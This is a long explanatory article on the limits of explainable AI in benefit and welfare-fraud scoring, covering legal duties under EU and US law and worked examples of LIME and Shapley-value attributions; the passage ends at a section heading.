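# The limits of explainable AI in high-stakes decisions: how to test an explanation, and what public bodies can require of vendors

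## Deciding what the explanation is for

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is a research field that develops methods for explaining the outputs of AI systems to people. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, trace the concern with explanation back to MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s with a large explanation component. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, date the organised field to 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began a programme to fund it. They add that researchers still disagree about whom explanations are for and how to measure whether one has succeeded. This disagreement matters most in high-stakes decisions, which are those with serious effects on a person's income, liberty, health or rights.

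A benefits agency might buy a system to score claims. The vendor, the company that supplies the system, has trained a statistical model on the agency's past cases. For each new claim, the model produces a number between 0 and 1 that should track the chance of error or fraud. The agency sets a threshold, and claims that score above it go to a caseworker for review. The caseworker is the official who uses the output to decide a person's case.

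Several governments work in roughly this way. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to assess requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, before any money is paid. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* is the official record, and the legal magazine Counsel describes the same sequence of score, threshold and staff review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that in November 2026 the department was also testing a model that helps to choose existing claims for review. Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) reports that US states are spending millions of dollars on untested systems to scan food-benefit applications. The best-documented cases are Dutch. Rotterdam used a model to pick welfare recipients for re-examination until 2021, and Amsterdam tried one called Smart Check in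 2023.

### Models that people can and cannot read

Buszydlik, Altmeyer and colleagues (2026) reconstructed Rotterdam's model from public documents in *Understanding the Affordances and Constraints of Explainable AI in Safety-Critical Contexts*. The model was a gradient boosting machine with 315 inputs. Such a machine adds up the results of many small decision trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about the claimant, and training builds each new tree to correct the errors left by the earlier ones. A person can read any single tree, but an input such as age can appear in a great many trees, and its effect in each depends on the answers to the other questions, so nobody can say in a sentence what age does to the score. The 315 inputs form 49,455 possible pairs, and it takes about five inputs to describe a group such as single mothers, against whom journalists found the model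 biased. Secrecy can add to the difficulty. The DWP, for example, told reporters that some of the criteria in its review model must stay confidential.

A readable model, also called intrinsically interpretable, is one whose rules or weights a person can follow, so the model serves as its own explanation. Amsterdam chose such a model for Smart Check, an Explainable Boosting Machine with 15 inputs, as described in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. In its basic form, this type of model has one curve for each input and adds up the values from the curves. Readability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Buszydlik and colleagues argue that even a logistic regression (in essence a weighted sum) would be inscrutable to a welfare recipient if it had 315 inputs.

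Vendors offer post-hoc explanations for models that nobody can read. A separate method, such as LIME or one based on Shapley values, computes these explanations after the model is trained. Two forms are common. A feature attribution gives each input a number for its share in one output. A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have changed the output, such as "with one fewer missed appointment, this claim would have stayed under the threshold". Both are local explanations, because they concern a single output. A global explanation describes how the model behaves over all cases, for example how much income affects its outputs across the caseload.

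A post-hoc explanation comes from a second piece of software, so it can be wrong about the model it explains. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how far an explanation matches what the model computes, from plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person. The paper's example is a text generator that learns from explanations written by people. Its sentences will sound right but may not match the model's calculation. In a benefits office, most caseworkers would find "irregular earnings" a sensible ground for a review even if the model gave earnings no weight. The paper suggests that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, since legal consequences can depend on it.

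Afroogh and colleagues argue that if a second model matched the original completely, the original would no longer be a black box, so every post-hoc explanation is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This argument works against explanations that try to stand in for the whole model, but it is weaker against a narrow claim about one output. Anyone with access to the model can check the counterfactual about the missed appointment by changing that input and running the model again. Broader claims are harder to check in practice. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they judge faithfulness by proxies, which rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts.

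### Five jobs for an explanation

An explanation that serves one purpose is useless to a person who needs it for another, according to *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022). In the benefits agency, explanations have to serve at least five purposes, mostly for different people.

Data scientists want to find faults in the model. Many explanation methods began as tools for them, as *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) notes, so the methods' value to anyone else is unclear. A rough explanation is enough for data scientists because they look at thousands of cases and, when something looks odd, can retrain the model and see whether the oddity goes away.

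The caseworker handling one claim has to decide when to trust the score, and information about the model may be the smaller part of what helps. *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI* (2026) uses the example of a welfare worker who handles reports about children. Useful information for this worker includes what colleagues decided in similar cases and what happened to children with similar histories, neither of which a feature attribution contains.

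The person affected may want to check and contest the decision. She needs to see the facts the agency holds about her and the reason for the decision, stated in terms she can dispute. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a loan applicant who learns that the lender's model counts age against him and can use this in court.

The person affected by a decision may instead want to know what to change, which is a different purpose for an explanation. The answer must then use inputs she can alter. In Górski's example, a borrower can cancel a credit card but cannot become younger. When Buszydlik and colleagues tried a published counterfactual algorithm on Rotterdam's model, some of its answers changed as many as 70 inputs.

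Finally, an auditor wants evidence that the system is lawful, and that evidence mostly concerns groups and procedures. The UK advances model, for example, is used in a service that made 1.4 million advances in 2024 to 2025. To decide whether continuing to use the model was reasonable and proportionate, the DWP weighed group statistics, the size of the fraud problem, the safeguards around the model and the delays that referrals cause claimants.

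Martens and colleagues put getting people to accept the system first on their list of purposes. Agencies and vendors both want that acceptance, and a plausible explanation can achieve it without being accurate. A buyer should therefore be wary of an explanation feature whose stated purpose is to build trust. A caseworker has to decide when to trust a score, so she needs explanations that sometimes lower her trust in it.

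### One refused claim

Suppose that the agency's threshold is 0.60, the average claim scores 0.31, and one woman's claim scores 0.63. A perfectly faithful feature attribution shows that three changes of address in two years added 0.16, two missed appointments added 0.11, and irregular earnings added 0.07, while everything else together subtracted 0.02. A caseworker opens a review, finds an undeclared savings account with a balance above the legal limit, and refuses the claim.

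The explanation is a good one for the data scientist. It shows that changes of address outweigh any financial factor. They may be a proxy for insecure housing, which is worth testing across the caseload. The explanation is less useful to the caseworker, because the addresses are correct and nothing in the list points to savings.

The attribution misleads the claimant. She could spend her whole appeal on the missed appointments, when the refusal is based on a bank balance and a rule. If the money belongs to her mother and she only manages the account, saying so might win the appeal, but nothing in the attribution would prompt her to mention it.

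The attribution does not show her what to change either. Knowing that a current value raised the score does not tell her what a different value would do. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) reports interviews with nine lay people about a credit application. Four nevertheless read attributions as showing which way to move an input, and seven made the reverse mistake of taking the inputs in a counterfactual for the most important ones. Suppose the agency also gives her a counterfactual, which correctly states that one fewer missed appointment would have lowered her score to 0.58. With that score she would probably have escaped the review, but she would still have had too much in savings to qualify.

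An auditor learns almost nothing from one applicant's case. Lighthouse Reports found that, among applicants who did not need investigating, the first version of Amsterdam's Smart Check flagged 43.88% of those without Dutch nationality and 25.86% of those with it. The model was readable, and none of its 15 inputs explicitly recorded a characteristic such as gender or racial background. A reader could have followed one applicant's score from start to finish without seeing the disparity, which appears only when someone counts errors by group.

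### The model, the system and the decision

The cause of the woman's refusal was outside the model. A model turns inputs into a score. The system around it includes the data fed into it, the threshold, any other business rules and the staff who handle the results. The decision is the official act that grants or refuses the benefit under the law.

*Researchworthiness*, the Municipality of Amsterdam's public register entry for Smart Check, describes a four-step process. The algorithm labelled an application as worth investigating or not. An enforcement employee then checked whether the label was right, a second enforcement employee investigated and gave advice, and an official from the income department made the decision. A complete explanation of the label would have covered only the first step.

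An attribution would also have left out the threshold, which was not part of the score's calculation. Smart Check sent applicants on for investigation when they scored above 0.56. Lighthouse Reports think this threshold was probably too low during the pilot. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas the city's ordinary process flagged about 7% of beneficiaries. An applicant with a score of 0.58 could face questions about her bank statements because of where the city had set the threshold.

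Official statements can depend on these distinctions. In an answer of 22 October 2026, published in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the DWP said that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". The trial that IBTimes UK reported the next month is consistent with that statement, because the model helps to select claims for review and staff decide what follows. But a claimant who asks why the department opened her file is asking about the selection, so telling her who makes the final decision does not answer her question.

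Buszydlik and colleagues identified five ways in which Rotterdam's system could have gone wrong. Even on the most optimistic assumptions about their quality, explanations could reasonably have helped with only two: staff misinterpreting the results, and recipients struggling to argue a complaint. Poor data, the failure to tell people that a model had picked them, and repeated investigations of people already cleared all had to be fixed in other ways. The count reflects the researchers' own judgement about hypothetical hazards and could differ for another agency, although their assumptions already favoured explanations.

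An administrative decision also needs a justification, which an explanation of a score cannot provide. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) distinguishes explaining a decision, which means identifying the main factors that led to it, from justifying it, which also requires showing why it is right, usually by appeal to a rule broader than the case. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, apply the idea to CalFresh, California's food benefit, with a method for checking the reasons given to applicants against the statutory rules. Górski thinks that technical explanations often create only the appearance of compliance, and he wants any legal right to an explanation to include the legal justification.

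The justification cannot replace the explanation, however. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) argues that a justification shows that an act was permissible but not how it came about, so it cannot establish that officials used their power by a proper procedure. The savings rule justifies refusing the woman's claim. But if changes of address were a proxy for nationality, the agency may still have wronged her by selecting her for review, along with many others whose claims were in order. She needs the legal ground for the refusal, a faithful account of how she was selected, and an account of how the caseworker got from the selection to the refusal. *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2021), a workbook for organisations that use such systems, treats the caseworker's reasoning as part of the explanation wherever a person has a meaningful role in the decision.

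### Four ways to fail

An explanation can suit its purpose and still fail. It is unstable if the reasons change when someone recomputes it, or when the input or the model changes in a way that should not matter. It is contradictory if another method gives a conflicting account of the same model output. It is unfaithful if it misstates what the model computes, for example if a lender's explanation cites stable employment but the model never uses it. People misread it if they draw a conclusion that even a correct explanation would not support, as the woman would if she mistook the attribution for the grounds of her refusal.

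## Establishing what the law requires to be explained

The woman whose claim the agency refused may be able to demand an explanation of the refusal, or of her selection for review, depending on where she lives and how much of the decision was automated. In any legal duty to explain, it matters who owes the explanation, to whom, and about what, and whether the text names a method or a standard of accuracy. Most of the rules below are clear on the first three points but name neither a method nor a standard.

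### The right of access in the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, puts the duty to explain on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. For a benefits score, this is normally the agency. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person can ask the controller whether it makes automated decisions about her and, if it does, for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences for her. Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to provide the same information without being asked. None of these articles specifies a method for explaining a decision or a measure of the explanation's accuracy.

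The right is certain to apply only to the decisions described in Article 22, which rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An agency whose caseworkers review every flagged claim can argue that it makes no such decisions. The EU's Court of Justice weakened this argument in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment on German credit scores, when it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The judgment may not help the woman with the undeclared savings account, because the caseworker refused her claim based on a bank balance. Her selection for review is more likely to qualify, but she would have to show that an investigation affects her as seriously as a refusal of credit.

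The leading authority on what the information must contain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic. The company pleaded trade secrecy in court and lost in 2019. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and had sent her a score that indicated very good credit, contradicting the assessment that led to the refusal. It supplied nothing more after the ruling, and the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough.

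CK challenged the city's decision in Vienna's Administrative Court, which appointed an expert to say what the company had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information. The Vienna court thought no one could verify the company's account without all of this, and it asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required the company to disclose it.

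The Court of Justice reasoned from the purpose of the right. Article 22(3) allows a person to express her view of an automated decision and to contest it, and she cannot do either effectively without understanding the reasons. The controller must therefore explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result, and she must be able to understand from the explanation which of her data were used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step does not meet this standard, because neither is concise or intelligible. The controller need not disclose the full algorithm, but it must provide an explanation even if the calculation is complex.

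The Court gave one example of what might be enough: for profiling like CK's, the national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. A company might tell her that two more years at the same address would have lifted her score above the operator's limit. This is a counterfactual explanation, although the Court did not use that term or make the method compulsory. An explanation of this kind can still be poor advice, even if it is true.

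The judgment comes closest to setting a standard of accuracy with the word "actually", which amounts to a requirement of faithfulness. The Court applied this requirement to the two conflicting results in CK's case. If the company had withheld the profile the operator relied on, CK could obtain it under the general right of access. The company also had to explain why that result differed from the one it had sent her. But the Court set no test for how closely an explanation must match the calculation, and did not adopt the expert's list for checking.

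The Court held that a controller cannot automatically refuse access on trade secret grounds. A controller that believes the information contains a trade secret, or other people's personal data, must give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court also held that the GDPR precludes an Austrian rule that normally excluded access wherever it would compromise a business secret. A vendor therefore cannot settle the question by marking a document confidential. The agency must still be able to produce the document, which depends on its contract with the vendor.

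### The AI Act and its moving dates

The EU's AI Act of 2024 divides duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. In the benefits example, the vendor is the provider and the agency is the deployer. The duties below apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists many such systems, including those that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits.

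Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the agency deploying it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where applicable, its capacity to provide information relevant to explaining an output. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. This includes being able to understand its limits, guard against overreliance (following its output when it is wrong), interpret the output correctly and disregard it when necessary. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools but does not name any. The accuracy figures that Article 13 requires concern the system's outputs, so a vendor could report them in full without giving any evidence that its explanations are faithful.

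Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives the claimant a right to obtain from the deployer clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on the output of almost any high-risk system in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects that the claimant considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an anonymous guide for deployers, notes that the deployer, not the provider, answers these requests, using information the provider supplies.

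Article 86 suits the refused claimant better than the GDPR does. It can apply even if a caseworker was involved, because the decision does not have to be fully automated. The "main elements" of her refusal would include the savings limit and the bank balance. She would still have to show that a model for selecting claims to review falls within Annex III, and that the refusal was based on its output. The first point may become clearer when the European Commission finishes its guidelines on classifying high-risk systems. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reports in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that the Commission published a draft in May 2026.

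The European Union has postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14, because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The amending regulation, known as the Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. The sections will apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

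On its wording, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not defer it. The article is in Chapter IX, which is not among the postponed parts, and the amending regulation does not change its text. The consolidated text reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps the general starting date of 2 August 2026. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, likewise advises that obligations the Omnibus does not specifically address keep their dates.

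It is much less certain whether a claimant can use the right in Article 86 yet. The article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in the postponed sections. An agency could argue that no system will legally be high-risk until December 2027. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that legislators would have said so if they had wanted to postpone the right.

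A second obstacle seems more serious. Under Article 111(2), "this Regulation" applies to high-risk systems already on the market when Chapter III takes effect only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Because "this Regulation" means the whole Act, the delay arguably covers Article 86 too, and a claimant whose benefits are assessed by an existing system might have to wait until 2030 to rely on that article. The grace period can also cover new purchases. According to the Omnibus recitals, it depends on when the first unit of a type and model went on the market, so a vendor can keep selling an unchanged design under the old terms. An agency that signs a contract in 2028 should ask when the vendor first sold the product.

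### SyRI and the power to strike down a system

Human rights law can apply to a whole system without a request from an individual. The Dutch government's SyRI (System Risk Indication) linked records from several public bodies to identify people at higher risk of committing benefit, tax or labour-law fraud. Civil society groups and individuals sued, and on 5 February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life.

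The government had refused to disclose SyRI's risk model and indicators, partly because people might change their behaviour to avoid detection. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system too opaque to check. Without the indicators, the judges could not assess whether SyRI discriminated against poorer neighbourhoods or migrants. The legislation also did not require the state to tell people SyRI had flagged them. The state therefore had to be open about the model with both the people affected and the court reviewing its use. The court did not prescribe a method of explanation or a level of accuracy. It weighed several defects together, so its judgment does not make every confidential fraud indicator unlawful.

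### Four answers from the United States

The United States has no general counterpart to Article 15 or Article 86. People who challenge a score often rely on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Two well-known cases had different outcomes.

A Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after reading a report that included his scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. The tool rated him high-risk, and the company kept its weighting of the factors secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without seeing how it was calculated. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument because he had been able to check the answers and public records that went into the score, and the trial judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court ruled that scores may not determine a sentence, and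 that reports containing them must carry written warnings about the secret weighting, the lack of a validation study for Wisconsin, and doubts about how the tool classifies minority offenders. *Loomis* therefore requires that the tool's limits be explained to the sentencing judge, but not why a particular defendant received his score.

The Houston teachers had more success in 2017. Their school district used a statistical model from the software company SAS to estimate each teacher's effect on pupils' test results, and could dismiss teachers with low scores. SAS treated the calculations as trade secrets, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores with the limited access the company allowed. A federal judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. He thought the proper remedy was for the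 district to stop basing dismissals on scores calculated in secret, rather than for SAS to disclose its trade secrets. The parties settled before trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers on scores they could not verify.

Neither court named an explanation method. The cases differ in how much the decision relied on the score and in what the person could check. Loomis could correct a wrong answer on the questionnaire but could not find a wrong weight, whereas the Houston judge was concerned with errors anywhere in the calculation. However, the Houston ruling was preliminary and came from a single trial judge, while *Loomis* was decided by a state's highest court.

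The main rules for federal agencies are in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), which Russell Vought issued as director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). The OMB oversees the federal agencies for the president. The memorandum governs "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights or access to government services. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, it can apply whether or not a person oversees the decision. AI is presumed to be high-impact when agencies use it as a principal basis for deciding on benefits or detecting fraud against government services.

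Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their impact, monitor them and train the staff who interpret the output. They must also give people affected access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate". These minimum practices do not require an agency to explain the output to the people affected. The memorandum comes closest to favouring a type of model in its request that agencies, when revising their internal policies, aim for models that are "inherently more explainable, where possible". It creates no rights for the public, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements. It does not cover state governments, so it does not govern their scanning of food-benefit applications.

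Lenders have a more specific duty that long predates the current debate. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The official commentary on the rule requires lenders to give the actual reasons, even when the applicant would not see how they relate to repaying a loan. It advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so "length of residence" is an acceptable reason on its own.

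In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, advised lenders that they have no defence if their model is too complex for them to identify the reasons for a decision. The next year it added that they may not tick the nearest item on the official sample form when the real reason is something else. These circulars interpreted the existing rule, so the duty to give reasons does not depend on the circulars staying in place.

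### Whether the methods can deliver what the law requires

Critics can argue that duties of this kind are impossible to meet. The Court of Justice requires a concise account of what the controller "actually applied", but a model as complex as Rotterdam's may have no account that is both concise and complete. If Afroogh and colleagues are right about post-hoc explanations, a controller using one can never be sure that it has complied.

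The courts, however, have mostly asked only for enough information to check and contest a decision. The Houston judge wanted teachers to be able to verify a score. The judges in The Hague needed the indicators, and CK had to be told which data counted and what might have changed the result. Much of this requires no explanation method. The benefits agency could give the refused woman her recorded addresses and appointments, the threshold, the caseworker's notes and the savings rule. It could also tell her exactly what she would have scored with one fewer missed appointment.

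This reply works less well for credit notices. A lender that must state the principal reasons has to rank the factors, and the ranking depends on the comparison it chooses. The commentary on Regulation B describes two acceptable methods and allows others. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, taken either among applicants who only just passed or among all applicants. The table shows how their results could differ for an invented applicant.

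| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of residence | 10 | 18 | 8 | 25 | 15 |
| Income | 20 | 24 | 4 | 26 | 6 |
| Card balances | 15 | 26 | 11 | 24 | 9 |

Her card balances are the main reason by the first method, and her length of residence by the second. With three factors, the choice of method changes only the order of the reasons, but on a scorecard with twenty it can change which four she sees. The law would accept either notice, and both would describe the scorecard correctly, but they would lead her to dispute different facts.

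A court can also read "enough to contest" as requiring very little, as one did in Loomis's case. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a national court might accept a single what-if statement, even if the person couldn't tell whether the company had chosen the least embarrassing example.

Several of these authorities make whoever chose the system bear the consequences when no adequate explanation is possible. The Court of Justice and the American credit regulator refused to accept complexity as an excuse, and the Houston judge would have let the vendor keep its secret but ended the dismissals. If a vendor tells an agency that nobody could explain its model well enough to satisfy the law, the agency has a reason not to use that model for the decision.

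## Finding out how an explanation is computed

The law rarely names an explanation method, so the vendor usually picks one, and the software applies further settings that never appear on the caseworker's screen. To produce most feature attributions, the software changes some of the facts in a case, runs the model again, and turns the differences in output into a number for each input. The methods differ in which facts they change, what they substitute, and how they divide the result among the inputs.

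An invented score is small enough to check by hand:

score = 0.1 + 0.1M + 0.5MI + 0.2A

M is 1 if the claimant missed a report, I is 1 if her income changed, and A is 1 if her address changed. Each is 0 otherwise. The term 0.5MI adds 0.5 only if she missed a report and her income changed, a combination that could easily lead to an overpayment. In one claim, all three are 1 and the score is 0.9. The table gives the score for every combination.

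| Facts present | None | M | I | A | M, I | M, A | I, A | M, I, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Anyone can read this model, so if two explanations of it conflict, the cause must lie in the explanation methods.

### LIME: a simple model fitted around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME makes many altered copies of a case, each with some of its facts removed, and runs the model on every copy. It then fits a linear model (a weighted sum of the inputs) to the outputs, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. The multipliers in this sum are the explanation. LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model, including one whose internals the vendor keeps secret.

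The software can run all eight combinations of three yes-or-no inputs, but with hundreds of inputs it has to draw a random sample of copies, and a different sample can produce different numbers. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made LIME fairly robust to this noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. A buyer can check how much the sampling matters for a particular model by rerunning the explanation with a new sample.

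The width of the neighbourhood is harder to notice, because repeating the calculation does not reveal it. The weight of each copy is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original case and σ is the width. A small σ makes the fit depend almost entirely on copies that differ from the original in one fact, while a large σ lets very different claimants count nearly as much as similar ones. The claim itself does not determine the right value of σ.

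The next table shows the effect on the invented score if the software runs each of the eight combinations once and D² is the number of facts removed.

| Width σ | M | I | A | Fitted score for this claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.90 |

The missed report counts for 0.35 or 0.59 depending on a setting that the caseworker has probably never heard of. The narrow fit describes what would happen if one fact about this claimant changed. The wide fit averages over claimants who may have little in common with her, and its estimate is off by about 0.12 from her actual score of 0.9. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear model may fit badly if the original model bends sharply near the case. They suggest estimating the error on the sampled copies and showing it to the user, and it is reasonable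 to ask this of any vendor that uses LIME.

LIME also limits how many inputs the explanation lists. With a limit of two, this explanation would omit the address change, even though it adds exactly 0.2 to the score.

These weaknesses matter less to a data scientist looking for faults. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that distinguished online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. They found that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". A rough explanation was enough to reveal this, and the researchers could confirm it in the training data, where 99% of the examples containing "Posting" were in the atheism class. A claimant who receives a single explanation cannot check it this way.

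### Shapley values: an average over every order

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. To apply it to a model, the software starts with a reference case, against which it measures each input's contribution. It then replaces the reference case's values with the claimant's, one input at a time, and records how much the score changes at each step. The change can depend on which values the software has already replaced, so an input's Shapley value is the average change it produces over all possible orders.

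The usual formula groups together the orders that give the same result:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group S of inputs that does not contain input i. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the claimant's values and the others are absent. The fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before i.

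For the invented score, suppose that the reference claimant has none of the three facts and therefore scores 0.1.

| Order in which the facts go in | M adds | I adds | A adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, I, A | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| M, A, I | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| A, M, I | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| I, M, A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| I, A, M | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| A, I, M | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

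The method credits the 0.5 that M and I produce together to whichever is added later, so averaging splits it equally between them. The three averages add up to 0.8, the difference between the claimant's score and the reference claimant's.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on this idea. They showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of one number per input, only Shapley values meet all three of the following conditions. The numbers must sum to the output, an absent input must get zero, and an input's number must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's usual settings as heuristic, and show that they can break the first and third conditions.

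*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) explains that this theorem applies only after someone has decided what v(S) means, and in particular what it means for an input to be absent. The paper lists several definitions in use, which give very different results for the same output. A vendor would therefore be wrong to cite the theorem as proof that its attribution is the only correct one.

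### Three main reasons for one score

Suppose the agency instead compares the claimant with someone who also missed a report but had no change of income or address. This reference claimant scores 0.2. Both women missed a report, so the explanation attributes none of the difference in their scores to M and the whole 0.5 to the income change.

A simpler calculation skips the averaging and adds each fact on its own to the all-zero reference. A missed report then adds 0.1, an income change adds nothing, and an address change adds 0.2.

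| Calculation | M | I | A | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, all-zero reference | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Missed report |
| Each fact added alone to the all-zero reference | 0.10 | 0 | 0.20 | Address change |
| Shapley values, reference with M = 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | Income change |

All three calculations are correct and defensible. Shapley values against the all-zero reference divide up the whole difference in score between this claim and one with nothing to report. Adding each fact alone shows its effect without the others, but leaves 0.5 of the difference unassigned. The reference with M = 1 suits an agency that wants to know why this claim scored higher than others with a missed report. But if a notice gave only the main reason, the claimant would check a different record under each calculation.

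For this model, it is better to write that missing a report while her income changed added 0.5 than to give one number per input. This is harder for a model like Rotterdam's, which has far too many possible combinations of inputs to describe in sentences.

The choice of reference can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a refused loan applicant who wants to know what she could change. If the reference case is the same age as she is, the attribution assigns nothing to age and covers only things she can change. The two methods for ranking credit reasons in the commentary on Regulation B also differ only in their reference.

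The attribution for the woman whose claim the agency refused compared her claim with the average claim, which scored 0.31. Comparing it with a claim that scored just below the threshold of 0.60 would have better explained why hers went to review.

### How SHAP shortens the calculation

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every group of inputs, and n inputs form 2ⁿ groups. Amsterdam's Smart Check has 15 inputs, which form 32,768 groups. For Rotterdam's 315 inputs, the number of groups has 95 digits. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 inputs, unless the software can use the model's structure.

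One shortcut is to average over a small random sample of orders, as Lundberg and Lee described in their earlier paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016). In the invented score, the missed report adds 0.1 in half of the orders and 0.6 in the other half, so a small sample can easily contain too many of one kind. With ten random orders, the income change would get a higher estimate than the missed report about 17% of the time, although its true Shapley value is lower.

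KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works on any model, takes a route closer to LIME's. It samples groups of inputs, runs the model on each, and fits a weighted sum to the results. Lundberg and Lee derived the one set of weights that makes this fit produce Shapley values:

weight = (n − 1) / [ C(n, k) × k × (n − k) ]

C(n, k) is the number of different groups of k inputs. With 15 inputs, KernelSHAP gives a group of one about 1,700 times the weight of a group of seven, and the same weight as a group of 14. LIME favours only the copies close to the claimant. The KernelSHAP weight is infinite when all inputs are present or all are absent, which forces the contributions to add up exactly.

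That total comes out right however few samples the software takes, so it is not evidence that the software took enough. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert, 2020) describes ways to detect when the estimates have settled and to calculate their uncertainty. A vendor can therefore put a margin of error beside each number, and a buyer should want one wherever the order of the reasons matters.

TreeSHAP calculates Shapley values for models made of decision trees, including gradient boosting machines like Rotterdam's. It uses the structure of the trees to calculate the values exactly, without sampling, in a manageable time. The arithmetic is exact, but Sarpong and Commey point out that TreeSHAP has two settings for absent inputs, which give different results whenever the inputs are correlated.

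### What goes in place of an absent input

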